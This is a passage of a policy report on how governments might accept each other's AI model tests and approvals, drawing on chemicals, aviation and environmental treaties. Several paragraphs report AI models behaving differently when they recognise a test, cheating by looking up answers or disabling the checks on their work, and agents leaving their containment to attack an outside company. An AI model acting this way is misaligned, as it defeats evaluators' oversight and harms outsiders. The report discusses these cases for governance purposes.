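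Testers will also overstate a model's general ability if they adjust their instructions until it does well on particular questions. NAAIMES recommends that testers keep 20 to 30 percent of the questions for the final test and not look at them earlier. However, a smaller final set makes the score less precise. With 100 questions, the final set might have only 25, and a score of 50 percent would then have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Two institutes could report 40 and 60 percent without their results conflicting, so a regulator who accepts either result needs to know the margin as well as the score.

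Test results depend on inference settings too, such as how much a model may reason before answering and how much randomness it uses. Even with the randomness set to zero, answers can vary. Testers also have to record which company hosted the model, because hosts may limit how much text it can handle or store its numbers less precisely to save money. NAAIMES warns that the same underlying model can therefore have materially different capabilities with different hosts.

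Under the guidance, testers should keep everything the model received and produced, the AI grader's records, and the exact versions of the model and the test software. With these, a foreign regulator could regrade the answers without rerunning the test. Chemical regulators have used archived tissue slides in the same way. When a pathologist re-examined slides from the 1983 study of glyphosate in mice, he reported a tumour in the untreated group that the first reading had missed, though other experts doubted that it was one. His finding weakened the case against glyphosate, and he could not have made it if the laboratory had thrown the slides away.

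Access is a larger obstacle, because evaluators usually need the developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards. Under the guidance, testers should state whether safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on shows what ordinary users can do with the model, but not what someone who stole it could do. If mutual acceptance covered only tests with safeguards on, a government worried about theft would have to ask for its own access. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adds that people use AI through applications built on models, so testing has to cover the applications too.

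Some AI tests need to be kept secret, which causes a problem that chemical regulators have never had to solve. OECD guidelines are public because a company can't train a molecule to pass a cancer study. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so the guidance suggests keeping questions or answers private. Tests about weapons also have to stay private because the questions and good answers could help an attacker. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to explain their purpose and methods fully but withhold such material.

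A regulator who must accept a result from a secret test is relying on the tester's word. Instead, governments could send inspectors to the institute that holds the test to examine the questions and sample logs, without taking copies, and report back on whether the test was sound. This would adapt the OECD's existing peer evaluation, in which inspectors check other inspectors and not the content of each test. The United States would have to give foreign officials access to its classified test of hacking ability, so these inspections would probably have to start among close allies.

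| Part of the system | Chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | More than 150 guidelines | Network guidance for automated tests only |
| Rules for conduct and records | Good laboratory practice | Recommended in the same guidance |
| Inspection of testers | National programmes | No common scheme |
| Checks on the inspectors | A foreign team every ten years | None |
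| Duty to accept results | Binding since 1981 | None |

The case for completing the table depends on the kind of test. Automated tests are cheap enough that institutes can often repeat them, and the joint exercises showed that comparing the results is useful. Trials with human beginners are much harder to repeat because they can take months. Repeating weapons tests is riskier because the questions could leak from any institute that has a copy. Accepting each other's results would therefore be most useful for tests that the July guidance leaves out.

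### When the model changes or notices the test

A laboratory that follows good practice records a chemical's batch and purity so that others know exactly what it tested. For an AI model, testers could record a digital fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. But a model's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, filters and tools, which a developer can change every week, so the results of even a short test can be out of date when the report appears.

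Chemical regulators sometimes accept data on one substance as evidence about a similar one, if the company can justify the comparison. AI regulators could agree on comparable rules for modified models. For example, a test of the underlying model might remain valid after a developer adds a content filter, while further training or access to new tools would invalidate it. Nobody yet has good evidence about which changes should require a new test, and a government with little tolerance for risk would require one after much smaller changes than a more tolerant government would.

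A harder problem is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, as the UN panel noted. NAAIMES asks testers to report when a model mentions that it suspects a test, but warns that a model may notice without mentioning it. The guidance also describes models that cheat by searching for the answers online or disabling the checks on their work, which laboratory rats don't do. Good logs help people catch cheating, but even perfect records are misleading if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Ten institutes running the same test by the same method might all reach the same wrong answer.

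Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. The laboratory tests were repeatable and well documented, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The equivalent check for AI would be to compare test results with records of how models behave in real use, but most of those records belong to the developers and their customers.

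## Accepting each other's approvals

Under mutual acceptance of data, a government accepts a foreign test result but still judges the product itself. Under mutual recognition, it also accepts the foreign certificate or approval. A company then needs one procedure instead of two, and regulators can concentrate on products that nobody else has checked. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe mutual recognition as a transfer of authority from the country where people buy a product to the country it comes from. They note that differences in risk assessment, evidence and regulatory goals hinder it. But governments can transfer more or less authority, and smaller transfers need much less agreement.

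### Certificates, equivalence and full recognition

Suppose an importing country requires cycle helmets to survive a two-metre drop. The exporting country requires only a 1.5-metre drop, but it also tests frozen helmets. The importer could recognise the exporter's work in three ways.

- **Certificate recognition.** A laboratory in the exporting country drops the helmets from two metres and certifies that they pass, and the importer admits them without testing them again. The importer keeps its own rule and has to trust only the laboratory and the officials who supervise it.
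- **Equivalence.** The importer accepts that the exporter's two tests protect riders as well as its own test does. It keeps its goal but gives up its method, so it has to trust the comparison and the foreign regulator's enforcement. Article 4 of the SPS Agreement requires a government to accept foreign food rules on this basis if the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's level of protection.
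- **Full recognition.** The importer admits any helmet that is legal in the exporting country, even one that protects riders less well. It has to be willing to live with the foreign government's goals as well as its methods.

In each case, the rider harmed by a bad helmet lives in the importing country. With a certificate, the importer can identify the laboratory that broke a known rule and stop accepting its work. With equivalence, the importer's own officials may have made the mistake when they compared the two systems. With full recognition, there may be no mistake, because the helmet met the foreign standard and the rider bears a risk that voters elsewhere chose.

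Trusting another regulator's approval can be dangerous, as aviation regulators have learned. Most accept the approval of an aircraft's home regulator after a limited review, and many did so after the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. China and the EU grounded the model before the United States did, and the EU's regulator examined the redesigned flight controls itself before letting the aircraft fly again.

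### Cassis de Dijon

The best-known case of full recognition concerns Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 percent, partly on the argument that weak drinks get people used to alcohol. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to allow the liqueur to be sold, since a label stating its strength would protect buyers well enough. The general principle is that goods lawfully sold in one member state may be sold in the others.

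Under the Cassis principle, a member state can still keep a product out for a pressing reason such as public health, if its rule is necessary and proportionate. For many goods that could seriously hurt people, the EU wrote common safety requirements instead of relying on the principle. The EU also has a court that can overrule a government, which no wider group of countries has.

Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only one other arrangement in which countries recognise one another's rules in this way, between Australia and New Zealand. Goods that are legal in one country may generally be sold in the other. But even these close neighbours with similar laws have permanently exempted most of the products that worried them, including medicines, hazardous chemicals, road vehicles, gas appliances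 and high-risk foods, though they can narrow the exemptions over time.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's certificates in six sectors. Designated bodies on each side would check goods against the other's rules, and neither side had to change its own rules. Chief executives on both sides of the Atlantic had lobbied for the deal under the slogan "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere".

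| Sector | What happened | What helped or hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 | Growing use of international standards |
| Electromagnetic interference | In operation since December 2000 | Light regulation |
| Recreational boats | In operation from 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emissions rules that the deal did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never began | The US workplace safety agency rejected European nominees |
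| Medicine factories | Original deal never began | The US drug regulator doubted national inspectorates |
| Medical devices | Defunct by 2003 | The two sides had different views of the risks |

By 2016 the agreement was working in only two sectors, which covered about a fifth of the trade negotiators had expected it to cover. Even there it was less useful than it looks, because in 1998 the EU began letting makers of telecoms equipment declare for themselves that they met its rules, so American exporters no longer had much need for a certificate.

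The EU and the US fell out over how to check electrical safety, not over how much electric shocks mattered. Under European law, manufacturers could vouch for most household appliances themselves, while the US agency, OSHA, wanted approved laboratories to test equipment used at work. OSHA received applications from laboratories in 15 EU countries, largely in languages other than English, and turned some down as incomplete. It also insisted on visiting the laboratories, which the Europeans thought went against the spirit of the agreement. The joint committee for such problems did little to solve them.

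The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was even more reluctant. Before accepting factory inspections by an EU country, it wanted to study that country's laws and practices and train its officials jointly. An FDA official said the agency would not compromise public health to improve the balance of trade. The FDA also complained that it had too little money for the work. However, Canada evaluated all 15 European systems in less time than the FDA had been given, so the obstacle was partly money and will.

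In 2004 the European Commission concluded that it should stop negotiating such agreements unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. That year, the EU and the United States reached a separate agreement to recognize each other's approvals of marine equipment. This was relatively easy because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

### Medicine factories and shellfish

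The deal on medicine factories eventually worked in a different form. Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors in 2012, and from 2014 its staff observed European audits of national inspectorates. The EU and the United States signed a new annex in 2017. The FDA accepted eight countries' inspectorates that November and all 28 by July 2019. Each side can still inspect any factory itself and still decides which medicines to approve.

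The regulators had similar standards for a clean, well-run factory, and both needed to free inspectors for plants in countries such as India and China. The FDA also assessed each national inspectorate separately, so it did not have to trust all of them at once. The goal was much the same as in 1998, but by now officials had watched one another work for several years, and recognition was no longer a concession in a trade negotiation.

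Recognizing food controls as equivalent took just as long. To classify the waters where oysters and clams grow, American regulators mainly measure bacteria in the water, while European regulators measure bacteria in the shellfish. Both want to stop people from getting ill from sewage. Trade in live shellfish had stopped by 2011, and it resumed only in 2022, after each side had found the other's controls equivalent. At first it covered producers in two American states and two EU countries.

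Golberg's *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check* also lists organic farming among the EU–US agreements with positive results. Under a 2012 arrangement, each side allowed its organic label on the other's organic food, except where their rules differed on a point that mattered to consumers. The EU allowed farmers to treat sick animals with antibiotics, so meat and milk from those animals could not be sold as organic in the United States. American growers could spray antibiotics on apple and pear trees against fire blight, so that fruit could not be sold as organic in the EU. The negotiators excluded these products, which let them agree on the rest without settling the disagreement about antibiotics.

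### When the goals differ

These cases support Nicolaidis and Shaffer's expectation, with one qualification. Equivalence and full recognition worked where governments already shared goals, and where negotiators or the governments themselves left out the products on which their goals differed. The dispute over electrical safety shows, however, that shared goals were necessary but not sufficient.

Recognising another country's certificates depends less on shared goals, because the importer's rule stays in force. Although the United States fought the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO, American officials run a programme that certifies hormone-free beef for export to Europe. In 1999 European laboratories found hormone residues in about 12 percent of the samples they tested of this beef, and the United States had to tighten its controls. The trade survived because both sides could identify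 and fix certification failures, whatever they thought of the rule itself.

### Common Criteria: recognition with a ceiling

About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards. Their shared method, Common Criteria, has seven assurance levels. These show how thoroughly a laboratory has examined a product, from basic tests at the first level to mathematical proof of the design at the seventh. They do not measure how secure the product is, but buyers with more to lose tend to ask for higher levels.

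Members used to recognise certificates up to level 4. In Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), their management committee proposed stopping at level 2 for most products, although two countries objected. The new limit took effect in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by BSI, the German cyber security agency. Products tested against a profile that member countries wrote together can still get wider recognition.

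The ceiling was lowered partly because the committee wanted results that different laboratories could repeat and compare, which is harder when evaluators have to use more judgement. A second limit was more clearly about the stakes. Under the earlier Common Criteria arrangement, members relied on one another's certificates for ordinary commercial products, but a government could decline to recognise a certificate if it meant to use the product to protect classified information.

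Smaller groups have gone further. Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), some European governments with long experience of working together recognised each other's certificates above level 4 for smart cards and similar devices. That worked well until the EU brought in a common scheme. Private firms do the certifying under this scheme, which has replaced national certificates since February 2026.

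The wider group requires governments to do or supervise this work. In Sweden, according to CSEC's *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), officials license the private certifiers and check each certificate before it can carry the international mark. A product that fails the check keeps its EU certificate but does not get the mark, so EU members can accept a certificate that their partners outside the EU do not.

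### AI has few approvals to recognise

AI companies would benefit if governments accepted each other's approvals. The US executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days for testing a model. If ten governments each took that long, one after another, testing would take ten months, and the model's successor might be ready before it finished. The governments could all test at once, but the developer would then have to support ten teams at the same time.

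*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) suggests that models approved under one framework, such as the EU's AI Act, should be recognised in the United States and Asia. However, governments seldom approve frontier models and mostly leave their release to the developer. China does check services before launch, but most other governments would have no use for a certificate about their political content.

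*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely. It counts 136 provisions on checking AI, of which 90 allow or require self-assessment and only 30 provide for an independent third party. A few allow either. Dubai's financial centre has the most explicit system of outside certification, under which its data protection commissioner can accredit certifiers.

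Article 39 of the AI Act lets a certifier outside the EU assess AI systems against the Act if its home country has an agreement with the EU and it meets the same requirements as European certifiers, or equivalent ones. But this applies to high-risk uses, not frontier models, and most companies with high-risk systems may assess those systems themselves. Independent certifiers matter mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need independent certification, such as many medical devices. The 1998 agreement collapsed for medical devices, among other sectors, though the EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand have worked well.

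Accreditation could supply some of the missing trust. National accreditation bodies check that certifiers are competent and accept one another's decisions through international networks such as ILAC, which covers laboratories. Disappointed with the 1998 agreement, the European Commission considered relying on these networks instead. They already cover certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how companies manage AI. But a certificate under that standard would show a foreign regulator only that a developer has a procedure for assessing its models, not that a particular model is safe.

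Frontier models have few assessors to accredit. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the main organisations that specialise in outside assessments of frontier AI are all in the United States and Britain, though a Shanghai laboratory's safety framework mentions outside audits. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they studied had stable arrangements for a group of tasks that includes recognising certificates and enforcing rules across borders.

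### Relying on London or Washington

Some governments already come close to relying on another government's tests. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, the British AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States given access to judge its safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The institute published its evaluation within a week. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

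CEPA's commentator concludes that London is the best place to get an independent appraisal in the next crisis. Other governments could use the institute's findings, but it has no power to approve or block a model, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop giving it access. CEPA also quotes Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributing its close partnership with Washington to Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. France or India could not easily gain that trust by building a better laboratory.

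American testing of hacking ability has the opposite problem, because the government has the power and access but keeps the test secret. Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust, which people extend without knowing everything, from confidence, which rests on knowledge of how the other system works. Common Criteria members build confidence by sending teams to watch candidate countries certify products and by periodically reviewing existing members. An ally told only that a model is below the classified threshold would have to rely on trust and could not establish equivalence.

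### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries instead of approving models one by one. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulation and enforcement met agreed standards for AI oversight, and that country would then license its own developers. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them specialised chips.

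The proposal draws on aviation, where the approach has worked. The US aviation regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in 2021, changed its aviation law and regained the rating in 2023. The FDA assessed European inspectorates in a similar way, but for only one task.

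Certifying countries would let governments that disagree keep their own laws and institutions, as long as these achieved the agreed result, and foreign officials would not need access to each company's secrets. But a certified government could still wrongly approve a dangerous model, and every country that recognized its certificate would then allow that model in.

The more serious difficulty is leverage over the United States. Mexico needed access to American airports, but most leading AI developers are in the United States, and few countries could refuse American goods on the grounds that software or chips in their supply chain came from an uncertified country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes that only countries with an internationally certified regime for frontier AI be allowed to import the most advanced chips. That would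 give the United States and its allies strong leverage over other countries, but it would provide none over the United States.

No government had founded either organisation by late 2026. American chip controls sort countries by how much Washington trusts them, but mainly for national security reasons rather than the quality of their AI regulation. The Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that placed most countries in a middle tier with limits on chip imports, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Both proposals also need governments to agree on minimum requirements for certified countries, which they have not done.

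### Who could recognise whose approvals

A kind of full recognition already exists by default. Nicolaidis and Shaffer point out that countries often accept foreign rules without deciding to, simply by letting products in, and that satellite television made this hard to prevent. Someone in Nairobi who uses an American chatbot relies on American rules and the developer's own judgement. A government can block a website or app, but it cannot recall a model that its citizens have downloaded. So the practical choice for most countries is between this passive acceptance and something more deliberate.

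EU countries hardly need to accept each other's approvals of frontier models, because one law applies and the European Commission supervises it. Britain and the United States could probably recognise each other's findings on hacking and biological weapons, since they fear the same harms and share secrets. Each could test models against the other's threshold without adopting the other's view of what risk is acceptable.

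Recognizing each other's certificates for specific dangers seems the most that the EU and the United States could realistically do. The EU's AI Office could accept American or British assessors who test a model against the EU's Code of Practice, which would not require Washington to agree with the Code. Treating American rules as equivalent to the EU's would require a federal rule to compare, and there is none on loss of control. California is a better candidate for equivalence because it requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the EU has its own versions of both requirements. California law lets officials accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least equivalent, but not yet under a European one.

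A transatlantic agreement would also be lopsided, because most of the models are American and Europe would accept most of the approvals. The EU complained of a similar imbalance over electrical goods in 1998. Smaller countries such as Kenya or Singapore have less to lose from an unequal arrangement and could announce that they will rely on the British institute's findings without asking for anything in return. They should reserve the right to withdraw, as recognition agreements generally allow.

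The United States and China are not close to accepting each other's approvals. Each would have to let the other's officials vouch for models that it regards as strategic assets, and neither would believe them. Bradley can imagine warnings passing to China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. A warning requires much less trust than a certificate, because a false warning only wastes the effort of checking it, while a false certificate lets a dangerous model in.

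## Minimum floors that everyone may exceed

A minimum floor is a requirement that every participant must meet and any may exceed. Countries do not have to accept each other's approvals, and governments with stricter rules can keep them. Plans to certify countries for AI oversight depend on such minimum requirements, which governments have not agreed on.

Suppose three governments each have a list of products they would ban at home, whatever the others did.

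| Country | Would ban | Bans it can keep under a floor | Bans it can keep under full recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lead paint, asbestos, mercury thermometers | All three | Lead paint |
| B | Lead paint, asbestos, DDT | All three | Lead paint |
| C | Lead paint, DDT | Both | Lead paint |

A and B could agree on a floor that bans lead paint and asbestos. If C joins, asbestos drops out, because C does not want to ban it. Without payments or threats, a floor contains only what appears on every member's list, so adding members never makes it longer. Full recognition of foreign approvals would produce the same common ban on lead paint, but A would also have to admit asbestos that is legal in C and thermometers that are legal in B, so it would lose the right to be stricter at home.

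Even a floor made only of bans that everyone wanted anyway makes it harder for a later government to drop one of them. A floor can also include measures that no country would take alone. Suppose a safeguard costs the country that adopts it $3 billion and saves each of two countries $2 billion in damage. A country that acts alone loses $1 billion, so neither government would adopt the safeguard by itself. If both adopt it, each spends $3 billion and saves $4 billion.

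### Persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention, which governments adopted in 2001, sets minimum controls on chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and travel long distances, and members may always adopt stricter ones. In the 1980s researchers found high levels of PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, in the breast milk of Inuit women in Arctic Quebec, far from the factories that used them. The treaty began with twelve chemicals and now covers more than 30.

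Any member can propose adding a chemical. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments first checks it against fixed criteria. For example, a chemical counts as persistent if half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil. The committee then assesses whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action, and examines the costs and available substitutes. It makes a recommendation, and the member governments decide.

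The treaty makes concessions to both sides of the argument about precaution. The fixed criteria require evidence of a hazard, so a government can't add a chemical on suspicion alone. Once a chemical meets them, a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding", and the members must decide "in a precautionary manner". The resulting ban is not provisional, unlike measures under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement.

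Exemptions handle much of the remaining disagreement. DDT harms wildlife, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, so members may still use it against disease. India, a major producer of the insecticide endosulfan, opposed listing it, and the expert committee had to vote over its objections. In 2011 the members added endosulfan with exemptions for particular crops and pests. These exemptions normally expire after five years unless the members extend them.

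Members try to reach consensus on a new chemical, but a three-quarters majority can add it. Each member then has a year to opt out of the addition. Some, including India, stated on joining that no addition would bind them until they ratified it. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. The minimum therefore doesn't bind every government, but an objector can't stop the others from going ahead.

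### Asbestos and the veto

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 demands much less than Stockholm but has had more trouble with objectors. Listing a chemical does not ban it. Each member states whether it will accept imports of the chemical, and exporting countries must make sure their companies respect the answer. The treaty aims to help governments that lack the staff to investigate every hazardous product themselves.

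By 2006 the treaty's expert committee had recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, which makes up nearly all asbestos still sold. IARC classifies every form of asbestos as carcinogenic. But a listing requires consensus, and a few countries that produce or use chrysotile have repeatedly blocked it, most recently in 2025. Canada, then an exporter, objected in 2011, dropped its opposition the next year and banned asbestos in 2018. Russia and Kazakhstan, two of the largest producers, have continued to object. Opponents argue that workers can handle chrysotile safely under controlled conditions, so they dispute the risk more than the hazard. They also fear that a listing would put buyers off.

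In 2023 some members proposed a second list, to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals that lacked consensus, but that proposal also failed. Dozens of countries have banned asbestos on their own, so the veto most harms countries that rely on the treaty for warnings.

Codex and these chemical treaties treat a minority differently. Under Codex, a majority can adopt a standard, which weakens the minority's position in trade law. Under Stockholm, a large majority can act and the minority can stay out. Under Rotterdam, one member can block the rest. An AI floor that required consensus for every change would give the same power to the country with the most to lose.

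### How the ozone treaty grew

To encourage other countries to join, the Montreal Protocol's first members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Countries that hadn't joined were exempt if they showed that they were meeting the treaty's limits. Since the first members made most of the world's CFCs, staying outside meant losing suppliers and customers.

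The treaty also gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to comply. India and China still did not join, because substitutes for CFCs were expensive and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by rich countries, to pay the extra costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

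In terms of the three lists, aid and trade measures led governments that would not have banned CFCs on their own to add them to their lists. The floor also rose after governments agreed on it. The 1987 text required rich members to halve their use of five CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 the members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The change then binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Countries therefore accepted a floor that others could raise without their consent, but only for chemicals they had already agreed to control. Regular reports from the treaty's assessment panels gave members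 reasons to tighten the limits.

### Harm that crosses borders

An import ban keeps hormone-treated beef away from a country's people, but a ban on an AI model would not protect them if the model escaped its developer's control abroad, or if someone in another country used it to develop a pathogen or break into their hospitals. Frontier AI is like CFCs in this respect, since CFCs released in one country damage the ozone layer that protects others.

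The right to be stricter protects a country less when harms cross borders. In the food trade, a low floor does little harm to a strict country, which can protect its people with its own rules. When harms cross borders, the strict country is still exposed to whatever the floor allows elsewhere. Suppose ten countries each have a developer whose models contribute a tenth of the world's risk of a serious cyberattack. If one country cuts its share by 80 percent, the total risk falls by 8 percent. If all ten cut their shares by only 10 percent, it falls by 10 percent.

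The example also assumes that criminals do not change models. If they do, nine countries' safeguards may achieve little while the tenth has none. Google DeepMind has said that its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem".

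National rules work better against harms from imported products, such as a foreign hiring model discriminating against women, so an international floor is less urgent for them. A floor could cover only cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and leave discrimination and political content to each government. This would also match governments' existing lists of risks, which overlap most on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

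The Montreal Protocol's methods for attracting members would be harder to copy. Restricting chip sales would put no pressure on the United States. Aid looks more promising for countries without frontier developers. They might agree not to host companies trying to avoid the rules in exchange for help with testing or early access to tools that repair software. A ten-year grace period would make little sense, since a single exempt developer could release a model to the whole world.

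### A common threshold for hacking

Anterola and colleagues tried to work out what a floor for frontier developers would look like, meaning a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company may exceed. They started from three companies' capability thresholds, which are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold depends on the additional harm a model could cause, OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold.

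The researchers converted these policies into expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They then estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos would add to that harm.

1. They took $500 billion as the annual damage from cybercrime worldwide without AI, and divided it among ten types of attack.
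2. They estimated that AI would increase the number of attacks and, for some types, the success rate. If anyone could use the model through a public interface, the additional damage would be $67.9 billion a year. About $49.7 billion would come from common crimes such as phishing, and the rest from more skilled attackers.
3. They compared this with a limit of $1 billion, a figure they took from California's frontier law.

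To stay below the limit, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to the model to about 1.5 percent of what it would be under public release ($1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015). It might do this by checking customers' identities, monitoring their use and protecting the model from theft. The calculation gives auditors a target, but does not show that any company's safeguards meet it.

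The paper acknowledges how uncertain these figures are. The plausible range for the $500 billion estimate runs from $100 billion, where the required access would be about 7.4 percent, to $1 trillion, where it would be about 0.7 percent. The researchers chose the division among types of attack so that it would add up to $500 billion. They also chose the figures for how much different kinds of restricted release reduce access, without citing evidence for them.

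Another gap is that California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a year's total, mostly from small crimes. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If better defences cancelled all the additional damage from common crimes, skilled attackers would still cause about $18 billion, and the required access would be about 5.5 percent. Even with all these changes, public release without further restrictions would exceed the limit.

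That conclusion still depends on the limit, which is a level of protection. A government with a limit of $10 billion a year would require access to fall only to about 15 percent. Governments could use the same method and still disagree by a factor of ten about the safeguards. A floor would have to use the most permissive member's figure, unless the others could persuade or pay that member to accept a stricter one.

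Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on a test instead of the dollar figures. Testers would have a model attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model would need extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps using no more than 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos completed the attack in six out of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two out of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed it.

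To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the rule requires the lower end of the statistical margin around the success rate to be above zero. But with the method the researchers chose, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeded once in ten attempts would have a lower bound of about 0.25 percent and would cross the threshold. The rule can also miss a model that has the capability, since one that succeeds on average in one attempt out of twenty would fail all ten trials 60 percent of the time. Both problems are easy to fix by running more trials and setting a minimum rate above zero, though governments would then have to agree on the rate.

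The same method did not produce a floor for biological weapons. Modern attacks are too rare to check the estimates against, and no test covers every stage from planning to release. For AI that speeds up AI research, the researchers looked for a definition that would fit all three companies' policies. They settled on a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months, which is 15 months of progress in three. They chose OpenAI's version over Anthropic's because a model has to be more capable to trigger it. As with the three lists, the common rule is the one that the least strict member already accepts.

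Nobody could enforce the floor yet. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared with others. They see the EU's Code of Practice or a later Californian law as possible ways to enforce one.

### Warnings and incident classes

A duty to warn other countries is a more modest floor. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could carry such warnings.

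The nuclear industry has a precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments that disagreed about nuclear power, and still do, adopted a convention requiring members to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border.

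Nobody can detect an AI incident abroad the way Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl. The victim of a break-in may notice it but not know that an AI agent was responsible, so a notification system for AI depends more on governments' honesty than one for nuclear accidents does. Reporting an incident also reveals something about the abilities and weaknesses of a country's models, which gives rival governments a reason to stay silent. Even a working channel does not guarantee an answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

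Governments also have to agree on what to report. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed common classes of AI incident. Nuclear regulators have used a common scale since 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7 based on harm to people and the environment, failures of the barriers around radioactive material, and failures of other precautions. A near miss can therefore receive a rating.

An AI incident scale based only on damage might give a low rating to the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. A scale that also considered failed barriers would rate it much higher, because the agents had left the environment meant to contain them and attacked an outsider. Disagreement over which scale to use is partly disagreement about hazard and risk. Reporting separate scores for damage and failed barriers would let a government that cares about damage and one that worries about loss of control use the same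 report.

Early ratings are often wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the accident. An AI scale would also need to allow revisions, because a quick, rough warning would be more useful to other countries than an accurate rating a month later.

### Limits measured by perplexity

A much more ambitious idea is to agree on how capable models may become before safeguards catch up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure for such limits based on perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the one after that a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better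 predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss because developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

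Such a limit would set a minimum level of caution, since every lab would have to stop there and any lab could stop earlier. It would also address the competitive disadvantage that makes governments and companies unwilling to act alone. OpenAI said that pausing its own training in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Perplexity reflects those gains, unlike the amount of computation, which the EU and California use. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity a much better direction than computation for this reason, in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Governments could also agree on the measure without agreeing on which harms matter most, just as the members of the Montreal Protocol could all count tonnes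 of CFCs.

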